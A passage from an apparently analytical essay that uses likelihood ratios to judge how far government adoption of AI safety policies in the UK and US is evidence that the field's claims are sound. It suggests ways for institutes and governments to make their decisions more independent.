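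Defenders can also point out that ministers and legislators with no ties to the network had to agree. If ministers approve all of their advisers' sound recommendations to adopt but reject half the unsound ones, the network member's ratio doubles to 2.25 and the reader's confidence rises to 69 per cent. If they reject only one unsound recommendation in ten, the ratio is 1.25 and the reader's confidence is about 56 per cent.

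The lower figure seems more accurate for the founding of the institutes in 2023. Few ministers could check a technical claim about AI, and an institute was a cheap and popular way to look prepared. Sunak committed the money before most of the network's people entered government, so it is less likely that the network made the decision, but the timing doesn't show how carefully he examined the field's claims.

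Politicians were more willing to refuse expensive or restrictive proposals, such as licensing. Their consent to such a proposal would therefore have been stronger evidence for the field than their consent to a cheaper, less restrictive one. But their refusals are only weak evidence against the field, because most AI bills of every kind failed.

### Signs of a more independent decision

Nobody can observe what a government would have done if the field's claims had been unsound, so outsiders have to look for circumstances in which it would probably have rejected them.

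| Sign | Where the cases show it | Where they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents adopt the claims | Trump's officials returned to testing in 2026 | Sunak's government had no quarrel with the field in 2023 |
| A new government keeps the policy | Labour kept the UK institute, and Trump kept most of the chip controls | Trump revoked Biden's AI order |
| Posts and grants go to open competition | NIST awarded its 2025 contracts for chemical and biological tests after a public solicitation | Matheny picked Buchanan, and Raimondo reportedly picked Christiano |
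| Outsiders review the evidence | The House Science Committee's leaders criticised the research before their committee backed a testing centre | Since June 2026 the US centre has published almost nothing about its tests of American models |
| Officials check the claim themselves | The NSA could see what Mythos did | The case for the 2022 ban on selling AI chips to China relied heavily on a forecast |
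| Officials accept some claims and reject others | Biden's order included RAND's reporting threshold but not licensing | Congressional offices don't reveal which of a fellow's ideas they turned down |

Adoption by a field's opponents can be strong evidence for its claims even if it was never likely. Suppose a hostile government would adopt the claims with probability 0.3 if they were sound and 0.05 if they were not. Adoption would then be six times as likely if the claims were sound, and would raise a reader who was 50 per cent confident in them to 86 per cent. The Trump administration's decision is probably weaker evidence than that, because David Sacks had already left his post and the remaining officials accepted only a narrower claim about demonstrable risks.

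An institute's survival under a new government is weaker evidence for the field's claims than it looks, because keeping an institute is easier than closing it. If Labour had a 90% chance of keeping the British institute if the claims were sound, and a 60% chance if they were not, then its decision to keep the institute raises the odds that they are sound by a factor of only 1.5.

Open competition helps only if people who disagree with the field apply, and the UK Taskforce gave sceptics little reason to. A government that wants independent advice may therefore have to pay for it specifically, for example by commissioning a team of sceptical computer scientists to examine the case before it decides.

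A testing institute could do something similar with little effort by announcing in advance which results would lead it to conclude that a danger was smaller than feared. If it then published the results whatever they were, outsiders would have more reason to trust its warnings, because they would know it had been prepared to reassure them.
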